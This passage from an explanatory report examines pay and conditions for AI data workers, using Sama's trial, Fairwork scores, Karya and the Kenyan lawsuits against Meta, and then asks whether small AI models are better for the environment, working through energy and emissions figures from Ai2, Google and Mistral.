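The main court case over this work is also in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator of Facebook content, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022, and a larger group followed in 2023. Some of them told the Associated Press that they had watched horrific content for eight hours a day for 60,000 shillings, or $414, a month (ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case because the company was not based in Kenya. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024.

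In April 2026 the employment court ordered a Meta director and witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination. The 187 former moderators allege forced labour, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and harm to their mental health (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The court had not yet heard the substance of their case, four years after Motaung filed his. Another 30 former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices. In November 2026 a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, because workers have to pursue the contractor while the client benefits (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators'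 Mental Health*, 2026).

Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data, also rejects the criticism. It told AFP (2025) that it matches or exceeds the minimum wage wherever it operates, warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time. This addresses the complaint about illegal pay but not the one about living wages, and it leaves unclear which hours the company counts.

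### How Fairwork scores an employer

Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, is the closest thing the industry has to an independent examiner. It scores companies out of 10, with two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company can get the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first. For pay, for example, the first point requires an outsourcing company to pay at least the minimum wage, and the second requires a living wage.

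Fairwork's researchers read contracts and policies, question managers, and survey or interview workers, whom they pay for their time. They show the company a provisional score, and the company can then send more evidence or change its policies before the final score. Fairwork gives a point only if it finds enough proof, so a zero means only that it could not confirm fair treatment, not that the company mistreats people.

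For its latest ratings of online work, Fairwork (2025) scored 16 platforms and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. The platforms include both general freelance marketplaces and sites for data work.

| Score out of 10 | Platforms |
|---|---|
| 8 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated |
| 7 | Creative Words, Terawork |
| 5 | Prolific |
| 4 | SoyFreelancer |
| 3 | Appen |
| 2 | Fiverr, Remotasks |
| 1 | Clickworker, PeoplePerHour, Upwork |
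| 0 | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer, Microworkers |

Most of the sites that AI developers use for labelling are in the lower half. Remotasks, which belongs to Scale AI, scored two points, both for conditions and none for pay. Only four platforms showed that most of their workers earned at least the local minimum wage, and none showed that it bargained with a workers' organisation. Among the workers, 31% had at some time not been paid for a job, and 38% had been paid late. Only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time.

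Some companies improve quickly once Fairwork contacts them. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, raised its Fairwork score from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes, mostly to its terms of service. The changes included a minimum wage policy and an appeals process. Fairwork warns that somebody needs to check whether the new rules help workers in practice, as its experience with Sama shows.

### Sama's trial and Sama's reputation

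Sama, formerly Samasource, has its headquarters in San Francisco and labels data in Kenya and Uganda. It built its name on giving formal jobs to poor young people, and it allowed economists to test the idea. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, report a randomised trial with 1,115 applicants to Sama's free ten-day training course. Chance decided which of three groups each applicant joined:

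- 281 got neither the training nor a referral.
- 286 got the training but could not apply for a job at Sama.
- 548 got the training and a referral to Sama, which still interviewed them.

About two and a half years later, the people with a referral were earning 37% more than those who had received nothing, a difference of 4,973 shillings a month over that group's average of 13,440. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Earnings were 60% higher for women and 26% higher for men. Those with a referral also rated their lives about half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

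Training without a referral did not raise earnings significantly. After 16 months those people were, if anything, earning less than the comparison group, and Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course had raised their hopes of a technical job that didn't exist. The benefit came from the jobs, then, and only half of the people with referrals ever got one at Sama. If the jobs explain the whole gain, the average gain for those who got one was:

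4,973 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 9,900 shillings a month

This is strong evidence that a job at Sama was much better than what these young people would otherwise have had. People who had since left Sama also seemed to earn more, though neither hiring nor leaving was random. By contrast, Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan labeller, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers see no value in his eight years of data work.

Sama's average pay in the trial was $301 a month including benefits, which Atkin and colleagues call generous because it was about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Workers typically did 22 shifts of nine hours:

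$301 ÷ (22 × 9) = $1.52 an hour

In January 2023 TIME reported that Sama's Kenyan workers had labelled data for OpenAI's ChatGPT, some of them for less than $2 an hour, and that the material had left many of them traumatised. Economists had praised roughly the same pay two years earlier, but now it looked like a scandal. Atkin and colleagues had compared it with what a poor applicant in Nairobi could otherwise earn, whereas critics compare it with what the client could afford or what the same work pays elsewhere. In the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Why Cooperatives for Content Moderators and Tech Workers in Africa?*, a writer who worked as a moderator in Kenya recalls earning $1.50 an hour when moderators in Europe and the United States earned more than $20.

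The trial did not measure trauma, and its report describes Sama's work as tagging images, classifying data and building datasets. Satisfaction among people who label photographs is weak evidence of how people who watch killings are affected. Sama nevertheless presented the trial as having "MIT validate our model". The trial validated the jobs only as a way of raising income, and only for the kind of work Sama was then doing.

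Fairwork's findings were much worse than the trial's. When it examined Sama in 2023, at the company's invitation, it could not award any points. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or promises, and its score rose to 5. When Fairwork (2025) returned, it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of the promises, and the score fell to 3, with one point each for pay, conditions and contracts. Sama did not let the researchers into its offices or allow a company-wide survey, so they found 32 workers through unions, academics and a public call. This method may have attracted people with grievances, though Sama could have prevented that by giving the researchers access.

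Part of the disagreement was about how to calculate a living wage. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, or $238. Sama says it follows the Anker method, a standard way of estimating living wages, but it left out food for dependants. Workers in both countries told Fairwork that they lived hand to mouth. Even so, Sama's lowest salary was higher than the averages in WageIndicator's survey, in which women earned 21,850 shillings and men 26,107 from their main platform or employer. The survey did not adjust those averages for hours. Sama may still be a better employer than most of its Kenyan rivals, even if it is a poor one by Fairwork's standards.

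Job security was the weakest part of the work. Sama had no permanent contracts, even for people with years of service. In February 2026, some workers told Swedish newspapers that they had to watch footage from Meta's smart glasses in which the wearers used the toilet or had sex. Meta ended its contract less than two months later, and Sama gave 1,108 people, about a third of its Kenyan workforce, six days' notice (WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026)). The timing does not prove that Meta was punishing anyone, but it may still discourage other data workers from speaking up.

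### What a certificate can show

Sama was also a certified B Corporation. B Lab, the non-profit behind the label, traditionally required a company to score at least 80 points on an assessment of its governance, workers, community, customers and environmental record. Companies answered a questionnaire, and B Lab checked the answers, mostly against documents. A high score in one area could make up for a low score in another, and a business designed to reduce poverty could earn points for that design. Sama could therefore hold the certificate while Fairwork found no proof of basic standards in its offices, without either body having made a mistake. B Lab introduced new rules in 2025 that set minimum requirements in each area.

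Humans in the Loop, which gives refugees labelling work, is another B Corporation, and it too changed its policies after Fairwork (2025) examined it.

Fairwork now issues its own certificates to companies that buy data work. A buyer earns the "Onboard" certificate while Fairwork is still mapping its suppliers and looking for risks. It earns the "Endorsed" certificate only after a later audit confirms lasting improvements. According to Fairwork, the process usually takes six to 12 months, and the follow-up comes 12 to 24 months after that. An Onboard certificate therefore shows that a company has agreed to an inspection, but it doesn't prove that working conditions are good.

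The newest evaluation, Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), examined Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. Tinkogroup made 15 changes during the evaluation. Workers can now refuse distressing tasks without penalty, and the company has to offer breaks and psychological support to those who accept them. But average earnings were about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, which is nearly twice the minimum wage but below local living wage estimates. The contractors had no paid leave, and some were still freelancers after three years. Rewriting a policy costs a small company little, while higher wages and sick pay add to its expenses every month. Fairwork heard from 23 of the workers and did not publish a score, so readers can't compare Tinkogroup with Sama.

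### Karya

Karya, an Indian non-profit, pays people to record, transcribe and check data in their own languages on a smartphone. It pays about $5 (455 rupees) an hour, up to 20 times the local minimum wage, according to NDTV. A woman in Chennai who films her housework for Objectways, a company that supplies data for robots, earns about 250 rupees an hour, according to Business Today (2026). Karya keeps around 30% of the value of each contract and passes the rest to workers, according to the Mulago Foundation, one of its funders.

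The hourly rate is high, but there are few hours. By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers:

$4.42 million ÷ 200,000 ≈ $22 each

At $5 an hour, that is less than five hours of work. Some people who signed up may never have done a task, so the active ones probably earned more. Karya's website profiles a chemistry student who earned $535 in two years and a mother in Andhra Pradesh who earned $2,762. These sums are life-changing for some families, though Karya calls the income supplementary. Workers may not earn more each under Karya's plans. The DRK Foundation, another funder, describes a three-year goal of reaching about two million workers with more than $20 million, or roughly $10 each. Karya has since set a target of $100 million in wages in India by 2030.

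Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, based on what workers said they had earned before. This is hard to interpret because 72% of its workers had no income of their own before joining, and a percentage rise from zero is undefined. Either the average leaves those workers out or it uses some other baseline. In an application to MIT Solve, a competition for social enterprises, Karya put the average previous income in the communities it serves at $156 a year. A 25.8% rise on that would be about $40, or eight hours' work.

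The $5 may also not cover all the time a worker spends. Karya checks each task before paying for it. A validator in Assam who had earned $1,500 said in Karya's 2025 report that earning this way is "not always easy" and takes effort and time. If a sample of workers logged their unpaid minutes for a month, the results would show how far the real rate falls below the advertised one.

Karya promises workers more later income than almost anyone else. It says that workers own their data and receive royalties whenever someone uses it. However, its list of results gives total wages without a separate figure for royalties, and some of its largest projects can't produce any. In Project Vaani, 48,000 workers created a collection of Indian dialects that anyone can now download for free. Royalties require the seller to restrict access to the dataset through a licence, so open release helps other developers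 but leaves the workers without royalties.

Most of the independent evidence on Karya doesn't measure whether its workers are treated better. Karya cites a randomised trial in 1,670 households in West Bengal, which it credits to J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials. Three times as many women took up a job when the work was flexible and they could do it at home. Such work matters in India, where more than 200 million women don't leave the house on any given day. The result shows that women wanted the work, but not what they gained from it. Nobody has yet published a trial like Sama's that compares the incomes of Karya's workers with those of similar people who were not offered its tasks.

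### Owners, employees and volunteers

The Gamayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative would give workers the most power, since they would own the business. Kauna Malgwi, who had challenged unsafe conditions as a moderator for a Meta subcontractor, helped start it. So far the cooperative has some members but no known product, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review article that praises it does not name a model, a dataset or a paying client. Recruitment is also difficult because many workers fear they could lose their current jobs if they join a cooperative, according to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium.

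Other former data workers have set up Techworker Community Africa, which includes a non-profit and a commercial data agency. Either group could refuse harmful work or split its earnings fairly if it won contracts, but the buyers are the same companies that hire Sama. Violent videos are just as hard to watch when workers own the firm, but the members can decide together how much of that work to accept and at what price.

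Small language organisations avoid some of these problems because their work is different. An isiXhosa speaker who reads magazine articles aloud for Lelapa AI, or a transcriber who listens to elders' interviews at Te Hiku Media, doesn't have to watch footage of people dying. Te Hiku's language specialists could also stop the release of a model, which gave them more say than workers have on any platform in Fairwork's table. But Fairwork's published AI evaluations cover outsourcing companies, and no comparable body has examined pay and contracts at the community organisations, so their good reputation on labour comes mostly from their own accounts.

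Commercial language companies have faced more scrutiny. Translated, an Italian firm with a network of more than 350,000 translators, showed Fairwork that most of its translators earned above their local minimum wage. Creative Words, a smaller company, scored 10 out of 10 with Fairwork in 2023, the only platform to have done so. Two years later it scored 7, and one of its translators complained of late payments and a lack of long-term stability.

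Some of the best-known community projects paid many contributors nothing. Masakhane's volunteers got authorship and training, and Common Voice's contributors mostly got the satisfaction of helping. Te Hiku promised its Māori speakers ownership of the 310 hours that they recorded. Money probably was not the obstacle there. Even if recording took four times as long as the finished audio, and Te Hiku had paid NZ$20 an hour, the bill would have been:

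310 × 4 × NZ$20 = NZ$24,800

People gave their time because they wanted the language to survive, and a wage might have turned the work into a small, dull job. Volunteering is fair when contributors share the purpose and have some control over the result. It is harder to defend when an organisation pays its staff and receives funding from large technology companies, or when a company can use the finished dataset to build and sell a product.

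### Would higher pay mean less work?

The usual objection to higher pay is that clients will buy less data or buy it somewhere cheaper, and that the workers who lose their jobs are poorer than the campaigners who spoke for them. Sama's trial gives this some support. Three in ten people in the comparison group were still unemployed after two and a half years, while those who got a Sama job gained a great deal. The Kenyan government also sees outsourcing as a source of jobs, and President Ruto has promised a million in services that depend on information technology. By late 2025 parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for abuses, and thirty-five workers went to court to oppose it.

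How much work would disappear depends partly on how much of the client's price reaches the workers. The rise in the price is the rise in wages multiplied by wages' share of the price. Suppose two contractors each raise wages by 50%. One already passes 70% of its income on to workers, as Karya roughly does, and the other passes on 20%:

50% × 70% = 35%, and 50% × 20% = 10%

The lowest-paying contractor can therefore raise wages with the least effect on its prices. Clients may still leave over a 10% price increase, but labelling is only part of the cost of a system that can take hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

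If clients have a fixed budget, doubling the hourly rate would halve the hours but leave total wages unchanged. Workers as a group would earn as much in half the time, although some might have no work unless the employer shared out the hours. Karya shares its work so widely that hardly anyone gets much of it. Sama gave fewer people a full-time wage, and its trial found large gains for them. Neither choice is obviously right, but readers can't tell which one an organisation has made if it reports only how many people it has "reached".

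Karya's growth is evidence against the simplest form of the objection. The total wages it paid rose 6.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, while its pay rates were far above the minimum wage. But it started from a small base and has charitable funders, so a commercial firm might not have managed the same.

The objection is also weaker for language data than for images. A company can move the labelling of street scenes from Nairobi to Manila in a few weeks, but it can't get Bhili speech from people who don't speak Bhili. It would have to do without the language, as companies often have. Speakers of a language that a company or a government wants can therefore bargain for a decent wage more easily than people who draw boxes around cars.

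When work can move elsewhere, an employer who raises wages alone risks losing it. Fairwork describes a "race to the bottom" in which platforms feel pressure not to improve. It proposes that buyers write labour standards into their contracts with every supplier, so that fair employers don't lose business to unfair ones. African Tech Workers Rising's *Organizing for justice in the digital supply chain* goes further and calls for technology companies to sign a binding agreement across the whole sector, with living wages, safe jobs and the right to organise. Unlike a Kenyan law, such an agreement would still apply if the work moved to another country. It would also give companies another reason to replace labellers with model-generated data.

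## Are smaller systems better for the environment?

Model-generated data can replace some data workers, but it moves part of the cost from wages to electricity. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a supercomputer to generate training data for Olmo 3, a newer family of its OLMo language models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that generating this data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from the final training runs.

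Advocates of small systems have long argued that these do less environmental damage, an idea that appears in the paper on large language models over which Gebru left Google. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022), Gebru and her co-authors pointed out that climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. They preferred models that get good results from smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, which take less energy to train on. But people use a finished model many times, which also takes electricity, and a small tool doesn't always need less for the same work.

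### What a green claim needs

Nobody can check a claim such as "our model is green" without some details:

- What the developer counted: a full count covers the final training run, the experiments and failed runs before it, everyday use, the manufacture of the hardware, and the water that cooling systems and power stations consume.
- The unit of work: "per request" treats a one-word label and a ten-page report alike, so an hour of transcribed speech or 1,000 words of output is usually a fairer unit.
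- The electricity: the same computation emits far more on a coal-heavy grid than on a hydroelectric one.
- The method: a developer may meter its machines or simply assume that the chips draw their maximum rated power, which overstated one model's use by a factor of 4.1 in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025).

These choices make a large difference. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two test projects got results per prompt that differed sixfold for the same open model from Meta.

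The basic calculation is short:

energy per use = (training energy + development energy) ÷ number of uses + energy of one use

emissions per use = energy per use × data-centre overhead × grid carbon intensity + the hardware's share

Data-centre overhead is the power the whole building draws divided by the power its computers draw. An overhead of 1.2 means that cooling and other equipment add 20% to the computers' power use. Grid carbon intensity is the emissions from generating each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The hardware's share comes from spreading its manufacturing emissions over its working life.

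### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a community group spends 2,000 kWh on building a small model, and that each use then takes 0.1 watt-hours (Wh). Its members could instead use a large shared model that takes 0.3 Wh per use, leaving out the energy that went into training it. The figures already include data-centre overhead. As 2,000 kWh is 2,000,000 Wh, the two are level after *N* uses, where:

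2,000,000 ÷ *N* + 0.1 = 0.3, so *N* = 10 million

The small model uses less energy in total than the large one only after ten million uses. After one million, it has averaged 2.1 Wh per use, seven times as much as the large one. An app with 500 people who each use it five times a day would take 11 years to reach ten million uses, and the model would be long out of date by then. A service with 100,000 uses a day would reach that number in 100 days.

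So far the comparison favours the large model, because its training is missing. Suppose that building it took 50 million kWh. Its share per use then depends on how often people use it:

| Large model's training | Large model, per use | Small model wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.30 Wh | 10 million uses |
| Spread over 1 trillion uses | 0.35 Wh | 8 million uses |
| Spread over 100 billion uses | 0.80 Wh | 2.9 million uses |

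Whether to include the large model's training depends on what the group wants to know. If it is deciding which tool to use now, it can leave the training out, because the company has already trained the model and a few more users add nothing to the environmental impact of that training. If it wants to know which way of building AI does less harm, it should include the training, because customers also help pay for the next model.

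Total emissions matter as well as emissions per use. On the grid in Austin, Texas, where Ai2 does most of its training, using 2,000 kWh produces about 660 kilograms of emissions, roughly an eighth of the annual emissions from an American home's electricity. A small model that is used fewer than ten million times is inefficient, but does little environmental harm.

### Building a model

Ai2 has published the most detailed accounts of the resources used to build a model. Its staff logged the power drawn by its chips several times a second, then added estimates for the rest of the server and the building. Its Olmo 3 models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems.

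| Part of the work on Olmo 3 | Emissions, tonnes | Water, thousand litres |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Generating training data | 675 | 2,621 |
| Final training runs | 647 | 2,512 |
| Manufacture of the hardware | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 4,251 | 15,887 |

If Ai2 had published figures for only the final runs, as most developers who publish anything do, it would have reported 15% of the emissions. The part usually left out is growing. For Ai2's earlier models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) puts emissions at 159 tonnes for development and 312 for the final runs. For Olmo 3, development emitted more than four times as much as the final runs. Morrison and colleagues explain that each new stage of training needs its own round of experiments.

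A group that fine-tunes somebody else's model avoids most of this. Ai2 used about 315,000 kWh on the final training of its 7-billion base model and 4,646 kWh on turning that into a model that follows instructions, or 1.5% as much. Other groups' fine-tuning can be cheaper still. Sunbird AI reported that the further training of its larger model for Ugandan languages took eight hours on eight chips. If each chip drew 0.7 kilowatts and Ai2's allowances applied, the final run used:

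8 × 8 × 0.7 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 94 kWh

That leaves out Sunbird's experiments and the training of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the base model Sunbird built on. There is no agreed way to divide the environmental impact of a base model among the groups that adapt it. If thousands of groups share one, each group's part may be tiny, which is a good environmental argument for open-weight models. A group that reports only its own fine-tuning should still name the base model, so that readers know the figure is incomplete.

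Small models can also take a great deal of training. The final training of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 emitted 31 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 emitted 420 tonnes. Developers now train small models on far more data than they used to, because a better small model saves computing every time somebody uses it. The extra training reduces total computing only if people use the model enough.

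### Using it

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for small systems. It tested 80 models trained for particular tasks and eight general ones, giving each 1,000 requests on the same type of chip and repeating every run ten times. When classifying text as positive or negative, one specialised model emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 requests. Two general models emitted 2.66 and 4.67 grams, about 8 and 15 times as much. A specialised model chooses from a few categories, whereas a general model picks its answer from its whole vocabulary.

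The gap was narrower for summaries, at 4–10 grams for the specialised models and 20–30 for the general ones, because both kinds have to write text. Transcription and translation tools also write text, so the summary result is probably the better guide to what a language organisation would save. On average, the general models classified text more accurately, so not all the extra energy was wasted. All the models are now old, and the largest general one had 11 billion parameters.

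Luccioni has since led the AI Energy Score, a project that rates models' energy efficiency from one to five stars, much like the label on a fridge. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* presents it as a way to compare models on the same task. Hugging Face runs all the official tests on one type of Nvidia chip and counts only the electricity the chip uses. On its leaderboard, energy use can differ sevenfold between the smallest and the large version of Whisper.

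A model's size is an unreliable guide to its energy use. In an early version of the AI Energy Score table, a model with 135 million parameters used 7.28 Wh. A model from the same family with 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 13 times as many, used 7.64 Wh, only 5% more. This is probably because the test handles one request at a time, which leaves most of a powerful chip idle with either model.

A small model that reasons at length can use more energy than a large one that answers in a sentence. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, and the AI Energy Score found in December 2025 that they used 30 times as much power on average as models without this ability or with it switched off, according to Fortune (2025). *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports a similar average, with problem solving using 25 times as much energy as ordinary conversation. For one model, the increase was from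 0.03 Wh to 0.6 Wh.

Accuracy also affects energy use. If a weaker recogniser makes somebody spend an extra hour correcting a transcript on a 50-watt laptop, the laptop uses another 50 Wh, about as much as 200 typical prompts by Google's figures.

### What Google and Mistral disclosed

In 2025 Google and Mistral published environmental figures for their own chatbots. Google measured the electricity used by the machines that run Gemini, including idle machines kept for busy periods. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency on a life-cycle analysis, which two other consultancies reviewed (Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025)).

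| | Google, Gemini | Mistral, Le Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The median text prompt | A reply of 400 tokens |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon accounting | After purchases of clean energy | The local grid's mix |

Mistral's emissions are 38 times Google's, but the two companies counted differently. Google's data centres sit on grids that emit an average of 345 grams per kWh. It subtracts the clean energy it buys, which brings the figure down to 94. Without that subtraction, and with Google's own figure for manufacture and other emissions:

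0.24 Wh × 0.345 g per Wh + 0.01 g ≈ 0.09 g

This is three times the published number but still a twelfth of Mistral's. Mistral's larger model, longer replies or broader accounting of manufacturing could explain the remaining gap, but the disclosures don't contain enough detail to tell.

The water figures are even less comparable. Google counts only the water its data centres evaporate for cooling, while Mistral counts water used over the life cycle. Ai2's Texas data centre evaporates none, so by Google's method Olmo 3 would have used no water. Power stations account for almost all of the 15.9 million litres Ai2 reports. If the power stations supplying Gemini used as much water per kWh as Austin's, they would add about 0.3 mL to each prompt, which would more than double Google's figure but keep it under a teaspoon.

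Elsworth and colleagues all work for Google, and they leave out training, users' phones and computers, and the networks outside Google's control. Their figures cover only text, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) points out. This is a large gap, since generating images took about 60 times as much energy as writing text in Luccioni and colleagues' tests. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* notes that Google never defines a prompt precisely. Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would also understate Google's total, because the heaviest requests use a disproportionate share of the energy.

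Even so, the figures seriously challenge the claim that smaller systems are better for the environment. Google says that the energy for a median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models, which implies that a year earlier it was about 8 Wh. At that level, the small model in the example would have used less energy overall than the large one after about 250,000 uses, but at 0.24 Wh it needs 14 million. A comparison with a large model can therefore go out of date within months. The typical request may also have changed by now, because people increasingly use models that reason or carry out long tasks.

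### The cost of waiting

A graphics chip can process many requests at once (batching). Its power use doesn't rise in proportion, so each person's share of the electricity is small on a busy server. Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the effect by sending the same 2,400 chat prompts to several models on a single chip, first all at once, then at eight a second, then at one a second.

| Model | All together | 8 a second | 1 a second |
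|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 Wh | 36 Wh | 160 Wh |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 18 Wh | 49 Wh | 358 Wh |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 33 Wh | 57 Wh | 386 Wh |

At one request a second, the smallest model used nearly five times as much electricity as the largest did at full load. A community group's lightly used server may therefore use more energy per answer than a big company's busy one, even if it runs a much smaller model.

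The test also understated how much energy a little-used server needs per request. The test's rate of one request a second adds up to 86,400 a day, while the app with 500 users gets 2,500. The measurements also left out the rest of the server and the power needed to keep a model loaded while nobody is using it. If a machine drew 100 watts all day, it would use 2,400 Wh just by waiting. Spread over 2,500 requests, that is nearly 1 Wh each, or four times Google's figure.

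Leaving hardware idle also wastes the emissions from making it. Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for these emissions, so Ai2 used an older estimate of 463 kilograms per chip and assumed a chip lasts four years. That is 13 grams for every hour of those four years, or 159 grams for each hour of work if the chip works only two hours a day. On a very clean grid, making the chip could then cause more emissions than running it.

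Small organisations can avoid much of this. An archive doesn't need its old interviews transcribed immediately, so it can process a week's recordings in one batch and then switch the machine off. Several organisations can share a server, and DAIR's federation of language groups could arrange this. A group could also rent time on a busy machine, although it would give up some of the control that makes owning one attractive.

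### "Runs on renewable power"

Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the mix of power stations on the local grid. Market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean electricity it pays for, wherever the power goes. Meta's emissions for two Llama 4 models were 1,999 tonnes by the first method and zero by the second. Buying clean electricity may help to finance wind and solar farms, but a certificate from a dam that has operated for decades changes little. To judge a purchase, it helps to know whether it led to new generation, and whether that generation runs on the same grid and at the same hours as the computers.

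Some computing runs directly on low-carbon power. Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs entirely on hydroelectricity, and counted the 149,000 kWh it used as zero emissions. A twin model trained elsewhere used less electricity, 114,000 kWh, but emitted 70 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so the choice of grid mattered far more than the difference in energy. Ai2 also counted the water for the hydroelectric run as zero, although Morrison, Na and colleagues, who reported these figures, say that hydroelectric plants lose water through evaporation.

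GreenPT, the service behind the University of Colorado's Genly assistant, says that it runs models only on renewable energy, though this claim doesn't cover training them. It also instructs its model to keep answers short, which probably saves electricity. The Media Economies Design Lab gives no energy measurements for GreenPT or for the small local models it tried first, so it is unclear which choice was greener. GreenPT's model is built on the GPT-OSS models, which Hugging Face found impressively efficient, but Hugging Face also warned that developers need to disclose much more before anyone can rely on such figures.

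Carbon offsets are even weaker evidence. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites a Guardian investigation that reported more than 90% of the rainforest offsets from the biggest certifier were worthless. The certifier disputed this. An organisation that relies on offsets should publish its emissions without subtracting the offsets.

### "Runs on your own device"

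Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app works on the learner's phone, and its synthetic voices can run on a tablet. This avoids the data centre, its cooling water and the idle server, but still uses electricity. A full smartphone charge takes about 22 Wh, so a task that uses 1% of the battery takes about 0.22 Wh, almost the same as Google's median prompt. Anyone can roughly estimate a task's electricity use by watching how far the battery falls over a hundred uses.

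A phone handles one person's request at a time, so it can't save energy by batching. But its owner has usually bought it already for other reasons, so running an AI app on it adds little or nothing to the emissions from making it. The first version of CorridorKey, by contrast, needed a graphics card that people would have to buy. For an occasional user, making the card could easily cause more emissions than running the program. A tool that works on an old phone and gives people no reason to replace it has a much stronger claim to being better for the environment.

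### Standards, labels and who has measured

A new standard may make these comparisons less arbitrary. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* extends an existing international standard, Software Carbon Intensity, to AI. It adds the emissions from electricity to a share of those from making the hardware, and divides the total by a unit of work, such as tokens for a language model. It uses a provider score for development and training and a separate consumer score for use, so that a developer can't hide a high-emission training run behind a low figure per answer.

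The underlying standard counts only location-based electricity, so a developer can't improve its score by buying certificates (Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*). Four organisations have tried the AI version on their own systems, and the Green Software Foundation planned to submit it to the International Organization for Standardization in 2026. Google and Microsoft are among the foundation's steering members. Their involvement makes large companies more likely to adopt the standard, but it also means that the firms with the most to lose from strict rules helped write the standard.

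No certificate settles whether an AI system is green. The AI Energy Score's stars, based on tests run by outsiders, come close to a label for efficiency in use, but they don't cover training or water. Closed models are also hard to rate because outsiders can't run them on their own chips. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, a French government ranking updated in June 2026, lists people's satisfaction with each chatbot beside its energy use per 1,000 tokens. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general models to document their energy consumption, The Decoder reports, but it doesn't require them to publish it.

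Most model developers, large or small, publish no environmental figures. Ai2, the non-profit with the fullest figures, is larger than small organisations such as Te Hiku or Lesan. It used 8.34 million GPU-hours on Olmo 3, excluding data generation. That is more than Meta reported for pre-training its two Llama 4 models, although Meta's figure leaves out experiments. The other well-documented case is BLOOM, an open model whose researchers counted training, idle machines and hardware manufacturing.

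A group with one server can measure its electricity use fairly easily. A plug-in meter records everything the machine draws in a month, including when it is idle. The group can divide that total by the hours of speech it transcribed and publish the result in a single paragraph on its website, along with the chip-hours it used for training and experiments, its base model and its electricity supplier. Outsiders could then check whether the small tool is better for the environment than the large one.

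### Cheaper use, and more of it

Greater efficiency can raise total consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because they made steam worth using for more purposes. This is called Jevons' paradox, or a rebound effect in milder forms. Morrison and colleagues suspect that small language models are an example, since developers now put them into phones and other products that had no language model before.

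Figures per use, including the scores in the new standard, can improve every year while total consumption goes up. If a tool cuts the energy per use from 0.3 Wh to 0.1 Wh, total consumption rises once people use it more than three times as often. Google's 33-fold improvement would likewise be outweighed if people sent more than 33 times as many prompts. Google didn't publish the number of prompts, but its data centres' total electricity use grew between 2023 and 2024.

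Community tools can cause a rebound too. A small model saves energy only when it replaces something that uses more. If people use it for work that nobody did before, it adds to energy consumption, however efficient it is. Most of Te Hiku's automatic transcription is work of this kind.

The emissions involved are small, however. Sunbird's Kinyarwanda recogniser takes nine seconds to transcribe a minute of speech. At that speed, a computer drawing 600 watts would need 525 hours to transcribe the 3,500 hours of native speech that Te Hiku has partly labelled. It would use about 315 kWh, which on Austin's grid would produce roughly the same emissions as one American home's electricity use in a week.

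## Can these organisations pay their way and stay independent?

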